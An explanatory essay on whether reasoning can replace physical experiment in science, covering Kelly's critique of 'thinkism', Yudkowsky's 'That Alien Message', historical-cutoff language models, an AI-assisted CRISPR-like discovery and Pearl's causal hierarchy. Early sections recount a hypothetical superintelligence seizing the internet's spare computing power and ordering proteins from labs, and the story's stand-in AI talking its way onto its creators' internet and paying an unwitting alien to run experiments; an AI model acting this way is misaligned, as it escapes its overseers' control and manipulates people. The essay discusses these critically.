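# Embodied experimentation in scientific discovery, and whether computation can replace it

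## The dispute over whether thinking can stand in for experiment

Scientific discovery combines reasoning with physical work. People form an idea about how something behaves, build apparatus, run experiments to test the idea, and correct it based on what they measure. Computers now do a growing share of the reasoning, and technologists and scientists disagree about how much of the physical work a sufficiently capable machine could skip. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, mocked the most optimistic view as "thinkism" in a 2008 essay of that name on his blog, The Technium.

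Thinkism is Kelly's word for the belief that thinking about a problem smartly enough is all it takes to solve it. He found it in writing about the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people design still smarter machines and progress becomes too fast to follow. He attacked a scenario from the Singularity Institute, an organisation that promoted work on that prospect. In it, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins in a few hours more, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that synthesise peptides (short protein chains). Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced devices. Kelly imagined such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

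The opposing claim is that the supply of intelligence sets the pace of science, so a machine far smarter and faster than people could quickly cure cancer or build a working fusion reactor, mostly by reasoning. In *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge argued by analogy that natural selection has to test each change by trying it in the world, while people can imagine what would happen and solve many problems thousands of times faster, and that a greater intelligence would widen that gap again. In 2001, as the pseudonymous writer chaotropy recounts in *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested that a thousand artificial scientists, each a thousand times smarter and faster than a human one, might do a millennium's work in a year.

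### Kelly's argument

Nobody fully knows how cells age, and Kelly began by arguing that no intelligence could work it out by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, because the literature does not contain enough of the relevant facts. Experimenters have to produce them first. When Kelly restated the argument in 2017 for the online magazine Backchannel, he added that experiments often yield contradictory data, which then require more experiments.

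Kelly next argued that most experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own rate, however fast the experimenter thinks. Particle physics also requires very large and intricate machines to find out what subatomic particles do. Without a collider, he wrote, even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new".

He also anticipated the reply that a computer could simulate the cell or the particle. His answer was that somebody still has to check the simulation against the real thing, which takes as long as the real process does. The 2017 version adds that a model runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. That may well be true of a complete copy, but a model can leave out a lot and still give the right answer.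 Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead with equations that ignore nearly everything about the Moon except its mass, size and motion. In biology, people often learn only by experiment whether the omitted detail changes the answer.

Some of these objections could be right even if others are wrong. The answer to a question about ageing might already lie in published results that nobody has combined, in which case slow cells would cause no delay. Or the data might be missing but quick to collect. Kelly's conclusion is milder than his title. He expected AI to speed up discovery, hopefully by a lot, and to ask questions that no human would ask. He denied that the discoveries would come within a day or a year of the machine's arrival.

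### The early replies

The fullest early reply, *Think Twice* (2013), separates two questions: how much data a given mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether anyone can run experiments faster than people are used to.

The essay appeals to history on the question of data. People often had the materials for a discovery for centuries without making it. The Assyrians had lenses some 2,700 years ago, yet nobody saw a cell until the seventeenth century. Ancient civilisations could have made hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. A cleverer population would presumably have made these discoveries sooner, but it would still have had to build the microscope and look through it. The lens example is therefore better evidence that intelligence brings experiments forward than that it makes them unnecessary.

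The essay's other exhibit is a portrait of Napoleon only six by seven pixels in size, about 168 bits of information, which half the participants in one study recognised. This too proves less than it appears to. The participants had seen Napoleon before, along with thousands of other faces, and the 168 bits only had to pick him out from what they already knew. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message", also from 2008, makes a much bolder claim about how far a mind could get on very little data.)

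*Think Twice* lists four ways to get more out of experiments: run them faster, use less material, run many at once, and choose better ones. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds in one automated cycle and transfers only 23 nanolitres of each. The essay also suggests that a higher intelligence might choose experiments well enough to learn from ten what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn, but it gives no measurements to support that ratio.

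Readers argued both sides on the forum LessWrong, where *Think Twice* was posted with an invitation from its author to comment. One pointed out that a very capable machine could combine far more existing data than people can, without new experiments. The author liked the point but asked for concrete cases in which such work had led to a breakthrough. Another reader named the Large Hadron Collider as the best current example of a case where intelligence helps least, because particle accelerators have nothing like the steady doubling that made computer chips cheap.

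The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. *Think Twice* grants that experimentation is "certainly necessary", and even the scenario that Kelly mocked includes a dozen laboratories and a courier. The two sides disagree about how much experimentation is needed. Kelly expected a goal such as immortality to take many generations of experiments on living organisms, while his critics think a better mind might need a small fraction of that work and finish it much sooner.

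### The experimental cycle

A baker whose loaves come out flat can go through the whole cycle in an afternoon. She suspects the kitchen is too cold for the yeast (the hypothesis). She puts half the dough in a warm cupboard and leaves the other half on the counter (the experiment). An hour later she compares their heights (the measurement). If the warm half has risen no further, she drops the idea and wonders whether the yeast is dead (the revision), and the cycle starts again. She forms and revises the hypothesis mostly by thinking, but she runs the experiment and takes the measurement on physical dough.

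People disagree about how much credit the thinking deserves. In the 2015 post *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, the organiser of a reading group argued that thought experiments can expose a confusion and prompt a real test, but are not evidence. In the organiser's view, only the test should change anyone's beliefs, even if it consists of looking up existing data. A respondent objected that picking one hypothesis out of a vast number already means judging it more probable than the rest. Another reader added that knowing which hypotheses to test is especially useful when tests are expensive. On either view, good reasoning can save the baker several wasted batches, but whether it could save her all of them depends on what she already knows about yeast.

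Five terms recur throughout the subject.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | A deliberate change to a physical system in order to observe what follows | Moving half the dough to a warm cupboard and comparing the halves |
| Intervention | Setting a variable to a chosen value from outside, rather than recording the value it happens to take | Turning a thermostat to 18 degrees, as opposed to noting how warm the room is |
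| Instrument | A device that turns a physical quantity the investigator cannot otherwise detect into a readable signal | A carbon monoxide alarm, which turns an odourless gas into a sound |
| Simulation | Computing how a system would behave from equations assumed to govern it | A flight simulator that computes how an aircraft responds to the controls |
| Learned predictor | A statistical model, trained on past measurements, that predicts the result of a new one | A phone app that estimates a journey time from earlier journeys |

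chaotropy tried a simulation and a learned predictor on the same real object, a double pendulum, in which one arm swings from the end of another and tiny differences at the start soon produce entirely different motions. Researchers at IBM had filmed 21 runs of it with a high-speed camera. The simulation used the standard equations for rigid rods, with eight coefficients fitted to sixteen of the runs. The learned predictor was a small neural network trained on the 287,768 frames of those same sixteen. Both then forecast the other five runs from a measured starting state. The equations followed the real pendulum for a median of 0.91 seconds and the network for 0.50.

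chaotropy then ran the equations twice, from two starting states that differed by no more than the camera's tracking error. The two forecasts parted after 1.40 seconds. Better equations could therefore gain about half a second, and beyond that point only a sharper measurement would help: a camera ten times as precise might extend the limit to about 2.5 seconds. A larger network might have done better than this one, as chaotropy acknowledges. The pendulum is also close to a worst case for prediction, and plenty of scientific questions do not ask where one object will be at one instant. Still, the test separates two things that the argument over thinkism tends to blur, namely errors that a better theory could remove and errors that come from not having measured finely enough.

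### Two senses of "embodied"

Kelly concluded in 2008 that useful AIs "have to be embodied in the world". On a strong reading, this means that a mind needs a body to understand things, so someone who had never lifted or dropped anything would not really grasp weight, however many descriptions they had read. The weaker reading is that an investigator needs some physical means of sensing and acting, such as a camera and a robot arm, or an email account and a laboratory that accepts orders.

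Both senses appear in Kelly's 2017 essay. He wrote that we "think with our whole bodies", citing the role of the gut's nervous system in decisions. He concluded that a mind in silicon would think differently from a human one, and he considered this difference AI's chief asset. He did not infer that such a mind would be unable to do science. For cancer and particle physics, he called for experiments, prototypes and failures, which require only the weak sense. Physicists who use a collider, for example, do not perceive the particles with their own bodies.

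Most of the later argument also concerns the weak sense. chaotropy objects to "non-physical AI", defined as a model with no active sensory or robotic interface to reality, which learns from recorded measurements and cannot run its own experiments. Connecting the model to equipment would remove the objection. The equipment need not be much like a person. A mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 chemistry experiments over eight days with nobody at the bench, choosing each batch based on the one before.

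Some apparent examples of the strong sense are really about data. In *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), Kelly wrote that language models already far exceed people in book knowledge but lack enough "world sense", a grasp of how things bounce, flow and go on existing when out of sight. The remedies he described are models trained on huge collections of video, including footage from cars that people drove. A system can learn from these recordings without having a body. The strong sense is more plausible for manual laboratory skill, where experienced workers often know how to do things they cannot put into words.

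### What the dispute turns on

Once we consider the weak sense, the dispute divides into four questions. Kelly and his critics disagree most directly on one of them, which is what a better reader can learn from existing data.

Another point in dispute is what people add to the record by acting on the world and building instruments. An archive holds only what somebody thought to measure with the equipment they had, and it cannot contain the behaviour of something nobody has built. chaotropy's example is the engine that lifted the Saturn V moon rocket. Engineers fired it at full scale roughly 3,200 times during development, about 2,000 of them to investigate a destructive interaction between the flame and the acoustics of the chamber.

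A third question is how much of that testing can be done with simulations and learned predictors. When Kelly reposted his essay on Substack, a reader replied that scientists now work with "digital twins", detailed computer models of real systems, and that experimenting on such a model is a form of thinking. If so, the line between thinking and experiment depends on how closely the model matches the real system. The reader conceded that no model would cover everything.

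The remaining question is whether one central AI can do the work of many investigators. *Think Twice* assumes that an AI could copy itself thousands or millions of times to supply any number of researchers. But copies would start with the same assumptions and might make the same mistakes, whereas human laboratories differ in their apparatus, training and surroundings. Kelly has come to favour many different AIs over one. In *Swarm Intelligence* (2026) he forecasts a society of countless different AIs instead of "one huge AI in the sky", and in a companion essay he asserts that no single AI will ever be as smart as all of them together. His analogies with hives and coral reefs illustrate the idea but do not test it.

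The answers bear first on how quickly the world would change after very capable AI arrives. The Independent reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2025 that "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute" AI could figure out how to cure cancer. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told investors AI could do it within a decade, and that the German politician Karl Lauterbach and a number of doctors called the timeline impossible. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, attributes the constraint to regulation and clinical trials, and governments could change regulation, unlike a cell's metabolism. If reasoning can replace most experiments, decades of discovery might arrive within a few years and leave institutions little time to adjust. If it cannot, the change would be more gradual, and whoever controlled the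 laboratories and instruments would hold much of the power over it.

In the long term, the dispute also bears on who does the investigating. If a single intelligence came to dominate the future and could do everything that a community of independent investigators does, the world need not lose any knowledge, though it might lose other things. But if it could not replace that community, knowledge could grow more slowly than it would with many investigators, and an error could last for a very long time because nobody outside was in a position to find it.

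## How much can be learned from data already collected

Kelly thought that nobody could work out ageing from the existing literature, because it contains too few of the relevant facts. In the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, argued nearly the opposite in his short story *That Alien Message*. He argued that people extract only a tiny part of what their observations could teach them, and that a much better mind could learn a remarkable amount from a few frames of video.

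### The story and its moral

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale. One day the stars begin to flicker, one each second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Astronomers record the changes as a string of bits. The flickering stops after about seven weeks, by which time they have 4,194,304 bits, roughly the contents of one small photograph.

Analysts soon notice that neighbouring groups of 32 bits resemble each other and that the string nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, so they lay it out as a grid, like the pixels of an image. After years of argument, the two remaining theories are that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space and that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern that grows from cell to cell by simple rules. To guard against theories that only fit the data already seen, teachers show gifted students only the first 32 rows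 and check their predictions against the other 224. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits match small movements in the five-dimensional space but don't fit any of the leading automata. The third grid reveals accelerations, which force a major revision. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected.

The senders turn out to be rather slow-witted aliens who run our universe as a simulation. The humans represent an AI, and the aliens represent us. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence with a webcam would have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading one. He added that a single frame might be enough if it showed how a blade of grass bends.

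The story's plot supports a weaker claim than its moral, because even a civilisation of geniuses relies on the aliens' laboratories. Humanity still does not fully know the aliens' physics when it talks its way onto their internet. There it reads a handful of their physics papers, learns more from the experiments than the experimenters had, and pays an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials.

### What one bit can rule out

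Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn only a finite amount from finite data. He says they cannot expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

Suppose an investigator asks a yes-or-no question to which every hypothesis gives a definite answer, and the hypotheses that predict "yes" have a combined probability of *p*. A "yes" eliminates the others, which have probability 1 − *p*. A "no" eliminates *p*. Since "yes" comes up with probability *p*, the expected elimination is

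*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is never more than one half and reaches it when *p* = ½. A lucky answer can do better. If *p* is 0.01, a "yes" removes 99% of the probability, but ninety-nine times in a hundred the answer is "no" and removes 1%.

Under this limit, twenty perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one hypothesis from about a million, and each further question doubles that number. But a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

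Yudkowsky's example of ideal data use is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from and discards those that fail to reproduce the data. It then predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions, where each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. After the string 01010101, for example, the program "keep repeating 01" gets much more weight than a longer one that spells out those eight digits and then switches to zeros. No real computer can carry out the scheme, since it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Yudkowsky uses it only to show how much could be learned from data in principle.

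The scheme also makes it clear when more data will not help. For any two hypotheses A and B,

(odds of A over B after the data) = (odds before) × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true).

If both predict exactly the same pixels, the last factor is 1, and a billion frames leave the odds where they started.

### Two apples and a webcam

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 reply by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, centers on this problem. In it, titotal agrees that the first frames would teach the AI an enormous amount, perhaps including the existence of solid objects in three dimensions, but the returns then fall off quickly. Once the AI has established that apples accelerate downwards at a constant rate, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

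Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, yet two apples falling side by side on video do not appear to move together. We can work out how much they should. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds each apple therefore moves ½*at*², or about 1.3 nanometres. (titotal's post gives an acceleration of 2 × 10⁻¹², having apparently skipped the division by 0.1 kg. As a result, it also has the apples moving a tenth of a nanometre in ten seconds and taking five days to collide in empty space, when the right answer is about 30 hours.)

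Even with the correction, a webcam could not measure the attraction between the apples. If 1,920 pixels cover a scene one metre wide, each pixel covers about half a millimetre, some 400,000 times the distance the apple has moved. Software that could locate the apple to a hundredth of a pixel would still be too coarse by a factor of about 4,000. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements, so averaging some 15 million recordings might give enough precision, provided nothing else pushed the apples together. But titotal puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, several billion times the attraction, and points out that two apples side by side could alter the airflow in a way that draws them together every time. Averaging would not remove such an error, because it always points the same way. Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus for the purpose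 to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory.

The video also fits many other explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To prefer Newton's law, the AI would have to assume there is an object out of shot with more than 10²⁵ times the mass of anything in view. General relativity is even harder to identify, because its predictions differ so little from Newton's in everyday conditions. titotal chose computer graphics for the two sample pictures, an apple and some grass, and neither of the programs that made them contained a law of gravity. One reader replied that whoever made the pictures must still live in a universe whose physics allows picture-makers to exist.

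The best replies conceded part of Yudkowsky's argument. One commenter, who declined to defend the three-frame claim, pointed out that a force law of Newton's form is also evidence for general relativity, since both theories predict it. The choice then depends on which theory is simpler, and Einstein's equation might look at least as simple as Newton's to a mind familiar with curved geometry. titotal conceded that it might to someone who already knew the physics Einstein knew, but not to someone who had only seen three pictures. Another commenter noted that a superintelligence could consider far more theories at once than a person can, so the "dominant" one could still have a low probability.

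Readers also disagreed about how long the winning program would have to be. One recalled Yudkowsky's estimate that the laws of physics take up about 500 bits, far less than a photograph contains. Another objected that the program must also account for the camera, the planet and the apples, which would take many more bits than the laws. A third guessed that all of it might fit into a few megabytes, but nobody did the calculation.

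Yudkowsky wrote only that the AI would consider general relativity. This is a weak claim, because a mind that worked through all of mathematics could list the theory before seeing any apple. Listing a theory is useful mainly because it shows which measurement to take next. If the claim is instead that three frames make the theory probable, titotal is right that the frames do not contain the evidence for it.

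### What people have found in old data

titotal names the orbit of Mercury as the big deciding factor in favour of general relativity. The long axis of that orbit slowly turns, and the pull of the other planets explains most of the turning but not all. The post gives the unexplained part as 38 arcseconds per century, an arcsecond being 1/3,600 of a degree. That was the estimate of the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier in 1859; the modern figure is 43.

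Le Verrier had already explained a similar discrepancy in the motion of Uranus. In 1846 he calculated where an unseen planet must be to cause it, and astronomers in Berlin pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Astronomers therefore had good reason to explain Mercury's motion by another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, but they searched for it and never found it. The same kind of reasoning from the same kind of data was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan, and astronomers could only find this out by making new observations.

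Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses Einstein's route to the theory as a test case for AI. Einstein did not start from Mercury. He started in 1907 from the thought that a person falling off a roof feels no gravity, which suggested to him that gravity and acceleration are the same thing. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations, wrongly concluded that they clashed with Newton's law for weak gravity, and published worse ones. Those predicted only 18 arcseconds for Mercury. Einstein returned to the abandoned approach in 1915, and on 18 November he announced that his new equations gave the correct orbit. A week later he presented the theory in its final form. For each orbit, it predicts an extra turn of

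6π*GM* / [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)],

where *M* is the mass of the Sun, *c* the speed of light, and *a* and *e* the size and elongation of the orbit. This comes to about a tenth of an arcsecond, and Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times in a century, which makes 43. Astronomers had measured every quantity in the formula beforehand, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

This is about the best case for reasoning from old data. Einstein ran no experiment, and observations that had been in print for half a century helped him reject a wrong theory and confirm a right one. But no amount of video of falling apples would have replaced the data he used. The observations came from generations of telescope work, and he also relied on experiments showing that gravity accelerates all materials equally, which the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed to about one part in a billion.

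*Think Twice* asked its readers for a case in which combining existing data had led to a breakthrough. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, had found a modest one in 1986. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Others reported viscous blood and clumping platelets in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other, and nobody had published the obvious inference that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Swanson turned this into a method of looking for an A and a C that nobody has connected, even though one literature links A to B and another links B to C. He later used it to link magnesium deficiency with migraine.

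The method produces far more candidates than true discoveries, because many things affect blood. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil did delay attacks in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not in the others. Swanson could not have learned of that difference from the older papers.

### Machines that know only the past

Language models are trained on far more text than Swanson read, but that text includes later discoveries, so it is hard to tell whether a model could have made them itself. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. Models are still a long way from passing this "Einstein test". Philip Ball reviewed the early attempts in *Nature* in 2026, and Zhang Jiaxin (2026) summarised the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* for the Chinese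 newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made one of the attempts with a model called GPT-1900, which NetEase's *Nature：AI重生到1900，这一世抢先爱因斯坦提出光量子* (2026) describes. The model has 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens, or word fragments, from books and newspapers published before 1900, and then on another 290 million from more than 2,600 historical works of physics and other science. He excluded any document that mentioned Einstein, relativity or quantum mechanics.

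One of Hla's prompts described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Light below a certain frequency frees no electrons, even if it is very bright. Above that frequency, brighter light frees more electrons, and light of a higher frequency gives each one more energy. The prompt also listed the classical assumptions that might be at fault. In one answer, the model suggested that light might consist of many separate parts with different frequencies. Einstein's 1905 explanation also begins with separate packets of light, but it adds that a packet's energy is proportional to its frequency. Physicists need that relation to calculate anything with the theory. Hla called the answer a flash of intuition and said that the model was far from rediscovering the theory. The model failed most of the other physics tasks.

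Even the flash is hard to interpret, because Hla had already picked out the phenomenon and set out the contradiction, which was a good part of Einstein's work. He also used modern Claude models to write practice dialogues and score answers during training, and a scorer trained on quantum theory can steer a model towards it without mentioning it.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care to exclude later information. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. To teach it to answer questions, they used only responses whose words came from a historical passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Asked about events before and after its cutoff, the model correctly described and dated 6.2% of the earlier events and 0.1% of the later ones. The few leaks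 included the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which entered the training data because library catalogues date a long-running periodical by its first volume. Talkie-1930, a larger model from another team, correctly named the US president of 1936.

Luo and colleagues also gave several models multiple-choice questions from school science tests, on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
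|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the gap between TypewriterLM and Qwen3-4B comes from modern wording. When the team rewrote a common-sense test in older prose, TypewriterLM gained about four points and Qwen3-4B lost twelve. Even so, TypewriterLM does no better than guessing on the harder school questions, so we can't use it to determine whether the physics of 1900 contained enough to infer relativity. Even a bright pupil might fail to infer it from books that contained enough information. Much of the relevant physics was also in German, and TypewriterLM was trained only on English text.

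Modern models know much more, but it is hard to separate their reasoning from their memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model with 20 billion parameters on pairs of rival explanations, asking which one reinterpreted the existing theory. Three pairs came from the history of science and two were invented. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time, no better than chance, when neutral labels replaced them. The exception was relativity, where it scored 100% either way because it could recognise the formula.

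Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, sees a more basic problem than size. He argues that language models are good at induction (finding patterns in many examples) and are quickly mastering deduction (working out what follows from premises), but are "structurally incapable" of abduction (inventing an explanation for something puzzling). Newton's theory of gravity fitted nearly all the data in 1907, so a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have gained almost nothing in accuracy by replacing it. Einstein imagined what a person in a falling or accelerating lift would feel, and Zahavy thinks an AI would need something similar, such as a simulated world in which it could cut the lift's cable and watch what happens.

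Zahavy's own account includes some objections to his claim. He grants that an AI could have noticed the conflict between Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, which was Einstein's real motive, and that a model given Einstein's premises could plausibly derive the equations. The central premise, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, was in print before 1911, so a model that passed Hassabis's test might have read the premise instead of arriving at it independently. An earlier cutoff would test Zahavy's claim better.

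Zahavy also cites a study in which Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems. The model predicted orbits well, but when they probed it for the law of gravity, they got a different wrong law for each system. Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that they tested whether models have yet moved from prediction to understanding, not whether they can. Other software has recovered conservation laws from simulated motion when its designers built in a preference for simple rules, so the orbit data were not at fault. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance, with small new abstractions of the AI's own, although it drew on ideas already in the literature. Zahavy holds that mathematics also needs abduction, and limits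 only his proposed remedy, the simulated physical world, to the physical sciences. The Erdős result is therefore some evidence against his claim, although a few small abstractions are much less than a new theory of gravity.

### A search through stored DNA

Biology offers a more practical test, because public databases hold far more DNA sequences than anyone has examined. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery from such data. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. According to The News International's *Anthropic reveals how Claude AI helped discover novel CRISPR-like enzyme* (2026), about 950 Claude agents, copies of the company's AI model working on their own, found the new system in the DNA of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The search took 21 hours,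 and Anthropic said that its scientists gave only high-level direction. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) reports that one agent spotted the CRISPR-like repeats "by eye" in the sequence.

Other researchers soon disputed who had found it first. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN article, Hunt (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said in September that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. As in the argument over historical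 models, outsiders can judge how much a machine worked out only if they know what information it already had and how much help it received.

The repeats are in the database, whoever deserves the credit for finding them, and if two groups noticed them independently, the find is more convincing. But as of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do.

In 1987, Japanese researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences now called CRISPR but could not explain them. In 2005, several groups searched DNA databases and found that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA, which suggested a defence against infection. Two years later, scientists at the food company Danisco exposed yoghurt bacteria to viruses and found that the survivors had added pieces of viral DNA between their repeats. When they removed those pieces, the bacteria lost their resistance. Anthropic has built its own laboratory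 to test what its agents find.

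## What acting on the world adds to watching it

The scientists at Danisco could not have learned what the viral DNA between CRISPR repeats does just by comparing stored sequences. If they had found that resistant strains usually carry this DNA, that could have meant either that the DNA makes bacteria resistant or that resistant bacteria survive long enough to pick up pieces of DNA from the viruses that attack them. They determined which explanation was right by removing the DNA from living bacteria.

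Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, divides questions of this kind into three levels.

| Level | Activity | Question about the bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | Do bacteria that carry the viral DNA survive more often? |
| Intervention | Doing | If we remove the DNA, will the bacteria die? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Would this bacterium, which survived, have died without the DNA? |

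Pearl writes P(Y | X = 1) for the probability of Y in cases where X happens to be 1, and P(Y | do(X = 1)) for its probability when somebody sets X to 1.

### Two machines with identical records

Two hypothetical machines each print a pair of digits, X and Y, every second. In machine A, a coin toss sets X to 0 or 1, and Y copies X 90% of the time and shows the opposite digit otherwise. In machine B, the coin toss sets Y, and X copies Y in the same way. Both machines print 1,1 and 0,0 in 45% of cases each, and 1,0 and 0,1 in 5% each. Any given printout is as probable from machine A as from machine B, so no amount of output would reveal which machine produced it.

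If someone holds X at 1, Y in machine A still copies X and equals 1 with probability 0.9, while Y in machine B still follows its own coin and equals 1 with probability 0.5. Over twenty such trials, the probability that Y equals 1 at least fifteen times is 0.99 for machine A but only 0.02 for machine B.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that these machines are typical. They describe a system by a structural causal model, in which each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables and random outside factors. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant, such as X = 1. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every model, complete knowledge of one level is not enough to answer every question at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random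 from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

Associations alone never determine the effects of every intervention. For any model, another can be built that produces the same records but responds differently to some intervention, often because a single hidden factor drives everything in it. For example, a machine C, in which a hidden coin drives both X and Y, could produce the same printouts as A and B. More printouts or a faster computer would not help to tell the three machines apart.

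Experiments leave some counterfactual questions open too. Suppose half the patients in a trial survive, both among those who take a drug and among those who don't. The drug might do nothing to anyone, or it might save everyone who would otherwise die and kill everyone who would otherwise live. A patient who took it and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. The trial cannot distinguish the two cases, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it.

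### What an assumption can do

Acting on the world can reverse a conclusion drawn from watching it. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if a health official gave everyone the drug, only 25% would survive, while 40% would survive if nobody took it. The drug looks effective because doctors mostly give it to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop high blood pressure.

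An analyst who knew how the doctors made their choices could still get the right answer from the records. Suppose the doctors considered blood pressure and nothing else that affects survival. The analyst can then look separately at patients with the symptom, who make up 23.75% of the population, and at those without it. All the treated patients in the first group survive, as do about 1.6% of the treated patients in the second, which gives

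P(survival | do(drug)) = 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25.

This matches what the official would find by treating everybody. The theorem rules out inferring the effects of interventions from records alone, but not from records combined with assumptions. The survival records cannot confirm the assumption, so somebody has to ask the doctors what they considered, or run a trial.

Sometimes it is enough to make the weaker assumption that a common cause will normally make its effects correlated. If two things vary independently but each is correlated with a third, the third is then unlikely to be their common cause. Algorithms use such patterns to work out the direction of some, but usually not all, causal links from observations.

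### How many experiments it takes

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments it takes to find all the causal links among *N* variables. In each experiment, the investigator randomises some variables, meaning that something like a coin toss sets their values and cuts them off from their usual causes. If the investigator can randomise only one variable at a time, *N* − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case no strategy can manage with fewer, however cleverly it uses earlier results. If the investigator can randomise any number at once, the figure falls to

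⌊log₂ *N*⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 1,000 variables, this is 10 experiments instead of 999.

Each experiment can test many pairs of variables at once, which reduces the number of experiments needed. To learn how two variables are linked, the investigator needs one experiment that randomises only one of them and a second that either leaves both alone or swaps their roles. The investigator can number 1,000 variables from 0 to 999 and write each number with ten binary digits. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomises every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one of the two variables and leaves the other alone. No number consists entirely of 1s, so another experiment leaves the randomised variable alone, and this is the second experiment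 the pair needs.

Ten experiments instead of 999 is almost exactly the saving that *Think Twice* hoped for from a higher intelligence, but cleverness alone does not produce it. The investigator also needs equipment that can set hundreds of variables at once. With a limit of *k* variables at a time, where *k* is less than half of *N*, the worst case becomes

(*N*/*k* − 1) + (*N*/2*k*) log₂ *k*,

or about 42 experiments if *k* is 100.

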